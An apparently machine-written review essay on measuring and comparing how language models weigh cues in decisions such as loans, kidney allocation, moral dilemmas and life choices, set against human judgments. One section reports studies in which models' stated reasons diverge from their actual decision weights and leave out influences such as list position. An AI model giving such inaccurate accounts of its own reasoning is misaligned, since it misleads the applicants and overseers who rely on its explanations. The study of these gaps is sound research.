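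Even after the guidance, no model's cosine exceeded 0.21. The shares measure how much a cue affects a model's decisions, but not in which direction, so the models may have given more weight to the right cues while still misreading some of the categories. The comparison doesn't establish whether a lender should want a model to copy such weights.

Feedback on their own weights helped the models even less. After Grok was told that it approved a smaller share of applicants than the historical 70 percent, it rated 99.5 percent of applicants as good. The 70 percent figure was misleading because the sample's compilers had deliberately included far more bad loans than usual.

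### What models say about their own weights

If the foundation asks the model what it considers important, the answer may not match the weights in the model's decisions. In the loan study, Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although that cue had little weight in its decisions.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this more thoroughly. Models from four families chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. According to those weights, the attribute a model named was the most influential only 61 percent of the time.

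The four weights predicted 80.4 percent of the choices, close to the limit of about 84 percent for any rule that ignores the order of presentation. The limit comes from the inconsistency of the models' own choices. Across 12 versions of the same problem (four prompts with the options or attributes in different orders, three runs of each), two of a model's choices matched about 73 percent of the time. Most of the choices that the weights failed to predict therefore reflected noise or an effect of the order.

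The models named a different top attribute from the fitted weights in 42 percent of the cases where the top two weights were closest and 11 percent of those where one was clearly ahead, so some of their wrong answers about themselves were close to right. To test whether the models' answers or the fitted weights were more accurate, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute favoured by the fitted weights changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. Both figures include some choices that would have changed on a rerun anyway.

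Models may also leave out influences that would be hard to defend. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), Baig, Gillani and Ali had twelve models recommend one of five invented hotels, with every feature assigned at random. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. On average, being listed first helped a hotel as much as a discount of about $12 a night, though for one model the equivalent discount was far larger.

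The importance that models gave to each feature in their explanations had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.85 with its actual effect. The models didn't mention the hotel's place on the list, and they cited its brand far more often than the brand's tiny effect justified. An applicant to the foundation who lost out because of the order of the files would therefore not learn this from the model's explanation.

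How the researcher phrases the question also matters. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small models whether features of a loan application would count for or against it. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio would count against it, but in one model's predictions a high ratio sometimes helped. The researchers didn't ask how each model had used the ratio, though, so a model could answer correctly from general knowledge about lending without any insight into its own decisions.

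In the same study, the language models relied most on a loan's grade, while a conventional statistical model relied most on its sub-grade, a finer version of the grade. Because grade and sub-grade overlap so much, the difference may hardly affect who gets a loan.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found, more encouragingly, that models further trained to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice could accurately report those weights as numbers. Training them to explain their decisions made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of decisions. Models can therefore have some knowledge of how they weigh attributes. For now, the foundation should still estimate the weights from the model's decisions and use its explanations as suggestions about which cues to record.

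### Who needs constant care?

In Poland, a disability board decides whether a person needs constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. Each expert judged ten cases. The models judged two versions of every case, three times each. Both experts and models rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no to the question about care.

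| Assessors | Average number of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Models | 3.57 |
| Physicians | 3.67 |
| Psychologists | 5.35 |

The physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of functioning, so they seem to have seen the same difficulties but disagreed about which ones called for care. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships, which may explain the disagreement. Most of the models defined the term as the physicians did.

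This looks like a difference in policy, but it could also be a difference in severity. If the psychologists were more generous overall, their extra "yes" answers would be spread over all kinds of cases, whereas if they gave more weight to communication, those answers would be concentrated on people who struggle to communicate. Cases that varied communication and self-care independently would show which explanation is right. The comparison with the models is also less certain than it appears, because Wodziński and colleagues counted repeated runs of the same model as separate assessors.

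They also conclude that both experts and models were inconsistent, because ratings of functioning had no significant relationship with the number of times an assessor said "yes". This is a different kind of inconsistency from a low R or ρ. The analysis appears to compare assessors' totals, so it shows only that assessors who rated functioning lower overall didn't recommend care more often. An assessor could still recommend care for exactly the people they rated lowest. Even an assessor who didn't could be consistent, because someone who functions well in most respects may need constant help with one thing.

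The models' descriptions of themselves were again a poor guide to their recommendations. They averaged 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, compared with 29 for the experts, but higher scores didn't go with a closer link between functioning and care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition of basic needs but didn't recommend care more often as a result.

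### Judging whether to trust someone

Lenders and employers also judge people's character. Hebrew University's announcement *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) describes 43,200 simulated experiments on how five models do this. The experiments covered five scenarios and varied the person's competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic details. Like people, the models favoured competence and integrity, but they applied these criteria more rigidly and often more extremely. Their demographic biases could also be more consistent than people's, and differed considerably between models.

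A model can look more prejudiced than a loan officer when it is only more consistent. If both count age against applicants equally but the model is less noisy, it will favour the younger of two otherwise equal applicants more often.

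## Do models weigh moral considerations as people do?

A model's moral weights can be compared with a person's only if the model has settled weights. One requirement is *transitivity*, which means that a rater who finds cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, should also find cruelty worse than disloyalty. If the rater instead finds disloyalty worse than cruelty, no scores for the three wrongs can reproduce the judgments.

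### Is there a ranking to compare?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for transitivity between January and April 2026. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025 and with reasoning switched off. Each question gave one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was morally worse.

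The wrongs violated seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A set with one wrong for each principle makes 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six such sets, which varied in severity, and showed every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of answers per model, or 60 in all.

They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error. A model may still favour one answer with a probability of only 60 percent, and the study used three tests that allow for this in different ways:

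- The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The strict test raises the requirement to 90 percent.
- The mixture test lets the model switch between several rankings, provided each one is transitive.

The mixture test can be harder to pass than the weak one. If cruelty comes above cheating in 90 percent of a model's rankings, and cheating comes above disloyalty in 90 percent, then both are true in at least 80 percent, so cruelty must come above disloyalty in at least 80 percent. A model that ranked cruelty above disloyalty only 60 percent of the time could pass the weak test but would fail the mixture test.

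Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test, 13 the mixture test and 8 the strict test, with 6 of those 8 coming from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models' orderings were weak or unstable. But 36 passes is far more than random choices would produce, because only about one in 400 possible patterns of answers to 21 pairs is transitive.

The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the circular preferences that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. If the pairs were listed consistently, a model that always chose the first situation could pass the weak test, but its ranking would reverse when the order did. Something close to this happened with Grok in one set, where physical care fell from first place to sixth.

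When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging, which is too sweeping, because averaging the two orders of the same pair is a reasonable way to cancel an order effect. Averaging over different wrongs is harder to defend, and since they did both at once, we can't tell which produced the ranking.

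The shared ranking is also little evidence of which principles the model applies. People had rated the physical-care wrongs as more serious than the loyalty wrongs in every set. A model that ranks trapping cats above an ambassador's joke about stupid Americans may be responding only to how bad each act is.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, had earlier found similar values across GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models of the time. They used 1,079 dilemmas written by GPT-4o, each with six possible actions representing six moral principles. When offered all six actions, every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. The pattern changed when the models had to accept or reject one action at a time. GPT-4o rarely picked the sanctity option out of six, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone.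 Llama 3 70B often picked authority out of several options, but then rejected it when it was presented alone.

Neither result has to be inconsistent. Someone can approve of an action and still like five others better, or dislike all six and pick the least bad. A model would be inconsistent if it rejected an action judged on its own but accepted another that it had ranked lower. The foundation would face the same problem if it asked a model to pick the best of six applicants and then asked whether each one deserved a scholarship.

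### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models, from 2024 and 2025, include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

The first experiment had 14 scenarios, which described each patient by age, number of child dependents and drinks per day before diagnosis. In nine, the patients differed in only one respect, and the other five involved a trade-off or a combination of differences. Each model went through all 14 in the same order as the human participants, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, and did this 60 times.

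Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependents in all three scenarios where only the number of dependents differed, choosing that patient in 65, 82 and 92 percent of runs. The models also disagreed with each other about trade-offs. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose a 32-year-old with two dependents over an 18-year-old with none in 97 percent of runs, while GPT-4o always chose the 18-year-old.

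Some of these differences may not reflect stable weights. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier answers from the conversation, or described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed. Nearly all the changes, across all the models, came in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents, which was also the attribute on which models differed most from people.

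In two scenarios, most of the models reversed the choice they had made at temperature 1 when the temperature was set to either 0 or 2. In one of these scenarios, they switched to the heavier drinker. Because the reversal was identical at both extremes, it looks more like a mix-up in recording the patients than an effect of temperature.

#### One attribute above all others

A second experiment combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems and skin cancer in remission) into eight patients. The models and 289 people compared every pair. They agreed on the best two patients and the worst two, but differed over those in between. People tended to treat age as more important than drinking, while many of the models did the opposite.

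Several models based their choices almost entirely on one attribute. The two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B chose the lighter drinker just as consistently. People were more flexible as a group. They usually favoured the young, but could prefer a healthy older patient who rarely drank to a younger heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

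Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine attributes more flexibly than models do. But a group can look flexible even if none of its members are. Suppose people must choose between two patients. 45 percent always choose the younger one, 35 percent always choose the lighter drinker, and 20 percent choose the healthier one, or the younger if both are equally healthy. If a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker are equally healthy, 65 percent will choose the young one. If the young patient has also had cancer, 55 percent will choose the old one. The group seems to weigh age against drinking and health, although each person follows a rigid rule.

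Weights can also explain why one attribute dominates a model's choices. With three attributes that each have two values, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same choices as a rule that uses the second attribute only when the first is tied, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that never trades age for anything else from one that gives age a very large weight.

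GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when they couldn't. Anyone comparing their weights with a doctor's would first have to choose between the two formats.

A third experiment avoided this complication by asking every question in a fresh conversation. It used pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, including the controversial ones. Models and people agreed when every attribute favoured the same patient. On several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models seemed to give more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, while people seemed to give more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. These differences in weight are only suggestive because there were so few pairs and so many attributes,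 but the models' repeated choices against the human majority are hard to explain as noise.

#### Coin flips

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in every kind of scenario, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but less than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

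GPT-4o, however, chose "No preference" for every pair when Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in different countries. A model may express no preference between nationalities but still choose between patients who differ in age or drinking.

#### Learning from people's decisions

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions from each person. Training raised the models' accuracy from between 54 and 58 percent to between 69 and 77 percent. The best of them, Qwen3 14B, did about as well as a small neural network and a decision tree trained only on the same decisions.

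Three very different methods all stopped at around 77 percent, so better training of this kind would probably leave much of the remaining error. The prompts didn't identify who made each decision, so when two people disagreed about the same patients, no model could predict both decisions correctly.

The trained models also began to flip coins, which none had done before. More than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the people's flips. Dickerson and colleagues see this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. It could also mean that people's coin flips are hard for anyone to predict, because they vary from person to person and perhaps from day to day.

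### Are people really less consistent than models?

Across the 14 kidney scenarios, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3 percent of their answers, and the models did so in between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of theirs. The two figures measure different things, though Dickerson and colleagues contrast the variability of human judgment with the determinism of AI.

The human figure includes both stable differences between people and the noise in each person's own ratings. Each model's figure comes from 60 runs of the same model, so it includes no differences between raters.

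The models' figures don't measure how often they disagreed with people, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results for the separate scenarios average 6.2 percent only if each run is compared with the model's own usual choice. It would therefore score zero if it made the same choice in every run of a scenario, even if most people chose differently.

A fairer comparison is with the other kidney studies, in which people departed from their own usual answer about 1 to 20 percent of the time. The models may still be more consistent than people, but 17.3 percent is the wrong figure to compare with the models' rate.

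Other evidence from Dickerson and colleagues suggests that individuals do follow fairly stable policies. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of that person's other 20. Eight language models shown the same 20 examples made little use of the information they contained about the person's policy, and predicted only 51 to 64 percent correctly, hardly better than without the examples.

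Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that a hospital might consult one model repeatedly where it would otherwise hear from many people. They are right that this would narrow the range of opinion, but so would replacing those people with a single doctor, even if the doctor had the same kinds of doubts as other people.

### Do larger models have more human priorities?

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with the millions of people who had answered the Moral Machine's questions about whom a driverless car should spare. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated each factor's average effect on a model's choices (the average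 marginal component effect, or AMCE), then measured the straight-line distance between the model's nine effects and people's.

Larger models were closer to people. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a distance about 21 percent shorter, so at that rate a model would need to be a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size explained about half the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale). Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models.

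The distance depends on decisiveness as well as priorities, because noise shrinks AMCEs. If L is the length of a list of effects (the square root of the sum of their squares), the distance D splits exactly into two parts:

D² = (L_M − L_H)² + 2·L_M·L_H·(1 − cosine)

The first part reflects how strongly the model and people respond overall, and the second reflects how differently they divide that response among the factors. This invented example has only two factors, age and number of lives.

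| | Effect of age | Effect of number | Cosine with people | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model with people's priorities but more noise | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Model with the opposite priorities | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Measured by distance, the model with the opposite priorities looks more human. A small model that answers almost at random has effects near zero, so it would move closer to people just by becoming more decisive in roughly the right direction. This could explain some of Takemoto's trend. Takemoto suggests that larger models may mainly be more consistent internally, without converging on one set of values.

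Large models could have the reverse problem. A decisive model with a typical person's priorities might look too extreme, because the human effects are averages over people who disagree and so are smaller than many individuals' own effects. Takemoto has published every model's nine effects, so anyone could calculate the cosines and see whether they also rise with size.

### Do the same details change their minds?

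Researchers can also compare weights by changing one morally relevant detail and measuring how far the answers move. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. They tested 22 models, from older open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off. Each model answered every version 60 times, with varied question formats and the options in both orders, so the shifts are unlikely to be ordinary noise.

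Most models usually kept to the rule in the original dilemmas, and the added details typically made them 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was different:

| Added detail | Shift in people's answers towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Family instead of strangers | 12.2 points |
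| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 points |

This looks like a difference in weights, but the human figures are imprecise. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so if the 132 people were spread evenly over four versions, about 33 judged each. The 3.9-point gap between the top and bottom rows is then only about one and a half times its standard error. We can be fairly confident that people respond to all three details, but not that they respond most to family.

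Sauter and Schirmer also found that models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people. OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model, matched the human verdict on 35 percent of the originals. When the suffering was made more vivid, its shifts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50 percent and 0.20.

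Low correlations are hard to interpret here. With about 33 answers per version, the standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma is up to about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model with exactly the same sensitivities as people would therefore correlate only modestly with the measured human shifts. With 20 dilemmas, any rank correlation below about 0.45 could also easily be due to chance.

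### Do good and bad acts add up?

G and the cosine are most informative when raters combine cues roughly by addition. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge people this way. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, first compared pairs of people, each described by a single act, such as returning a lost wallet. Zhang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, in which an act's rating rises when it wins a comparison. The models then compared people described by two acts.

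The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 percent of the variance in the ratings of the pairs. Some of the rest must be noise, since each act and each pair took part in only about 15 comparisons per model. But different models' ratings of the same pairs correlated at 0.94 on average, and the sums of their ratings of the two acts correlated at 0.91. If the models' errors were independent, each set of ratings is at least about that reliable, and correcting for noise would raise the 73 percent to at most 85 percent. At least 15 percent of the variance would then be a stable departure from simple addition.

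Zhang and colleagues found that models rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong higher than a person with two minor virtues, even when the acts added up to nearly the same total. The advantage was positive in all ten models and averaged 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55 percent of comparisons instead of 50. An analyst who fitted additive weights to these judgments would get an R that understated the models' consistency.

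Twenty-five people also judged ten of the comparisons. When one person's acts were clearly better in total, 91 percent of their choices agreed with the models' ratings. On five comparisons that tested the bonus for extreme virtue, 62 percent agreed. All ten models' ratings favoured the same person in each of these five. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more uniform than people.

This comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of kidney choices. The human figure is a share of individual choices, whereas a model counts as favouring someone if that person's rating is higher by any margin. Ten models that each preferred the extreme virtue 55 percent of the time would look unanimous, even though they favoured it less often than the people did.

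### Which life would you choose?

A model's weights came closest to people's in a study of what people want for themselves, which is not quite a moral question. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. In March and April 2025, about 2,900 Americans chose which of two lives they would prefer, several times each. A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 was given the same choices. The human results had not been published, so the model couldn't have learned them.

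The instructions described GPT-5.4 as an adult American, so the study tests how well the model can reproduce people's preferences, not what it would favour if asked for its own judgment.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choices | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Test-retest correlation | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with a person's choices, corrected for noise | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

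GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Its low noise explains part of this, as the test-retest correlations show. The bottom row shows the figures after Spearman's correction for noise. GPT-5.4 is still ahead, but by less.

The rest of the model's lead probably comes from siding with the majority. If 80 percent of people truly prefer one life and 20 percent the other, two random people will agree 68 percent of the time, but a model that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 80 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the average split was close to 80/20 after removing noise. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in 86 percent of cases when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first, each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

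#### What is a longer life worth?

To compare weights, Abdel Haq and colleagues divided the effect of each attribute by the effect of income. These ratios show how much income a rater would give up for a longer life or an easier job, and they aren't distorted by random answers.

| GPT-5.4's valuation compared with people's | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | about 45% higher | about 127% higher |
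| Avoiding hardship at work | about 31% lower | about 75% higher |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance. But with reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life at more than twice what people did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. So reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at reproducing what they would trade for a longer one. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have picked the version whose weights differed more from people's.

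Both versions matched people more closely on everything else in the stories, such as family, career and friendships. With the varied details held constant, GPT-5.4's valuations of the 28 stories explained 84 percent of the variance in people's valuations when the model answered immediately and 58 percent when it reasoned.

GPT-5.4's valuations were more like people's when it answered immediately than when it reasoned first. But when it answered immediately, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the order effect was much smaller and in the same direction as people's.

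GPT-5.4 could predict what Americans tend to want, but its predictions didn't get noticeably better when Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children. Even the respondent's answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and long life didn't noticeably help.

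## When is a stable difference a difference in values?

Suppose the foundation has both raters score every file several times, so that most of the noise averages out, and the model still gives much less weight to need than the staff member does. The model may place less importance on poverty, but raters with the same values can also give consistently different scores, because a judgment also depends on how they use the scale, what they know and how they interpret the question.

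### Scales and thresholds

The foundation can correct for severity, as with the models that graded Portuguese essays, and for a wider or narrower spread of scores. An uneven scale is harder to correct. For example, the staff member may save scores above 80 for two or three applicants a year, while the model spreads good applicants evenly between 70 and 100. To test for this, the foundation can show each rater pairs of files, in both orders, and ask which applicant is better. If they choose the same applicants, they differed only in how they used the numbers. If the model keeps choosing the applicant with better grades where she chooses the one with greater need, the scale doesn't explain their disagreement.

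Yes-or-no answers also depend on how sure a rater has to be before saying yes. In pilot work for *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them recognized more than 16 percent of the AI messages, although two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written them. The models also rated their confidence, and Laubrock used these ratings to compare each AI message with each human one. Opus 4.6 had rated the AI message as more AI-like in 69 to 90 percent of pairs, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20 to 34 percent. The yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown that Opus could often tell the messages apart but had a very high threshold for answering "AI", while GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like.

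A threshold can itself express values. Let p be the probability, in a rater's opinion, that an applicant deserves a grant. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the rater should say yes when

p > cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the staff member thinks turning away a deserving applicant is three times as bad as funding an undeserving one, her threshold is 0.25. She and the model could then disagree about who gets a grant even if they agree on every p.

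The foundation can check by telling both raters how bad each mistake is and what share of applicants usually deserve a grant. If the gap closes, they had been making different assumptions. Such information can have a large effect. In Laubrock's main study, telling models that 80 percent rather than 20 percent of the texts were AI-written moved their thresholds towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never in the other direction. If a gap remains even when both raters know how bad each mistake is, it may well be a difference in values.

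### Missing knowledge and misread questions

A weight can also reflect a belief. Suppose both raters reward good grades only because they expect pupils with good grades to finish their degrees. Each rater's weight on grades is then how well the rater thinks grades predict finishing, multiplied by how much the rater values finishing.

| | Link between grades and finishing | Importance of finishing | Weight on grades |
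|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Model with the same values, different beliefs | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Model with different values and beliefs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The model that uses the same weight as she does has different values, while the model that shares her values uses twice her weight. To separate belief from value, the foundation can ask each rater to estimate every applicant's chance of finishing, separately from the score. It can also give both raters its records of how well grades have predicted graduation and have them score the files again, which should shrink any difference that came from beliefs.

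The raters may also be answering different questions. The model may take "deserving" to mean that an applicant has earned the money, while the staff member takes it to mean that the applicant needs it most, much as the Polish physicians and psychologists understood "basic life needs" differently. If defining the word brings the model's weights close to hers, the wording probably caused the difference. This test works only if the definition doesn't specify the weights, because telling the model that need counts twice as much as grades would close the gap whatever had caused it. With a word like "deserving", it is also hard to tell a misreading from a moral opinion, because the raters' disagreement is partly about what people deserve.

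### A second lens inside the model

A rater may have the right information and understand the question, yet not use that information in its answer. This is hard to observe in people, but researchers can record a language model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Laubrock therefore adds a second lens to Brunswik's lens model. The first lens turns the cues in a text into an internal state, and the second turns that state into an answer.

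To study the first lens, Laubrock used *linear probes*. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each number in the internal state, so that the weighted sum is high for AI texts and low for human ones. If the probe also works on new texts, the internal state contains information that distinguishes AI texts from human ones, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

For the answers, Laubrock used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. *Sensitivity* is how well a rater's graded preferences separate the two kinds of text, and the *criterion* is the threshold for giving one answer and not the other. The measure of sensitivity is

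d′ = √2·z(A)

where A is the share of pairs in which the AI text gets the stronger preference for "AI", and z converts that share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a negative d′ means that the order is reversed. A general leaning towards "human" lowers every text's score by the same amount, so it moves the criterion but can't reverse the order.

Laubrock tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after *post-training*, the training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the median d′ converted back into the share of pairs in the right order.

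| Pairs in the right order | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| Answers before post-training | 44% | 51% | 56% |
| Answers after post-training | 31% | 44% | 49% |

People in a separate experiment put about 82 percent of the chat pairs in the right order. Post-training lowered the models' d′ by 0.34 on average, enough to take a model from 50 percent correct to about 41 percent. All six model families declined on average, two of them only slightly, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three versions of the prompt.

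The probes learned from labelled examples which features indicated AI writing in each set of texts, and the models did not, so the probes' results don't establish that the models knew who had written the texts and failed to say so. Classifiers that counted words did at least as well as the probes, and a probe trained on the newspaper articles put the chats in the wrong order. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but in these chats the students used more long words. Laubrock suggests that the models may have an outdated stereotype of AI writing, which would make this partly a case of missing knowledge. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers on the chats in 8 of 11 tests, but the post-trained models remained worse than their base versions.

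#### Statements with "not"

A second task gives clearer evidence of a failure in the second lens. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models. Yet the base version of Apertus put only 27 percent of the pairs in the right order, and the base version of OLMo 2 ordered 71 percent correctly. Both seem to have responded to whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, Apertus ordered about 100 percent of the pairs correctly and OLMo 2 about 99 percent.

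A probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it, so Laubrock also copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. Copying only the states at the words after the statement, halfway through the network, made the Apertus base model answer correctly. Copying the states of the statement itself at that depth had no effect. But in OLMo 2, fine-tuning had also changed how earlier layers represented the statement.

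The fine-tuning data for these two models contained thousands of true-or-false questions but, as far as Laubrock could find, none about who wrote a text. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a small fine-tuning set for OLMo 2. Compared with the same training without those texts, this raised the share of newspaper pairs ordered correctly from about 48 to 94 percent but lowered the share of chat pairs from 51 to 34 percent. Probe results at the text itself hardly changed. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers without changing most of what it represents about a text.

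#### Moral judgments

These tests rely on an answer key, and nobody has one for how much need should count. A researcher could train a probe on the majority's moral ratings, but its success would show only that the model's internal states contain information about what most people think. A person can know what her neighbours think and still disagree with them. So if the model's answers differ from the probe's predictions, the cause could be a failure in the second lens or a difference in values.

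Parts of the method still apply. Many moral judgments depend on facts, such as whether a patient consented. If the model's internal states distinguish "she did not consent" from "she consented" but the model gives both the same verdict, the foundation should check whether the model misread the case before concluding that it gives consent little weight. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also applies, because we can compare how two raters order the cases without knowing whose order is right.

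### When moral content affects grammar and prices

Models can also mix up different kinds of good. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an act and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. People's ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05, but many models failed to keep them apart. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" 8.2 on average, while Qwen2.5 7B rated it −3.8.

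A second set of sentences put a product in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist while the narrator donates a kidney. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of what the products were worth correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings of the sentences but only 0.30 with the logarithm of the products' actual prices.

Noise doesn't explain this, because the models' average ratings were very stable, with a median reliability of 1.00 for morality and 0.96 for economic value. The models rated ten sentences at a time, in 100 random selections, so they rated each sentence about 15 times. Ratings of the same sentence had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, even though the models always chose the most likely next token. Cho and colleagues attribute this variation to the other sentences in each selection.

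We can work back from the reliability of an average of k ratings, ρ_k, to that of a single rating:

ρ₁ = ρ_k / (k − (k − 1)·ρ_k)

With 15 ratings and a ρ_k of 0.96, ρ₁ is about 0.62, so a single rating of each product would be rather unreliable. Averaging removes most of the variation between ratings, but the influence of the moral content remains.

Is this stable difference a difference in values? Cho and colleagues changed the prompts for the models that had shown a clear effect. These are the average correlations between the models' moral ratings and their other ratings:

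| Prompt | Grammar (11 models) | Economic value (19 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| With example ratings | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| With a definition | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.10 | 0.18 |

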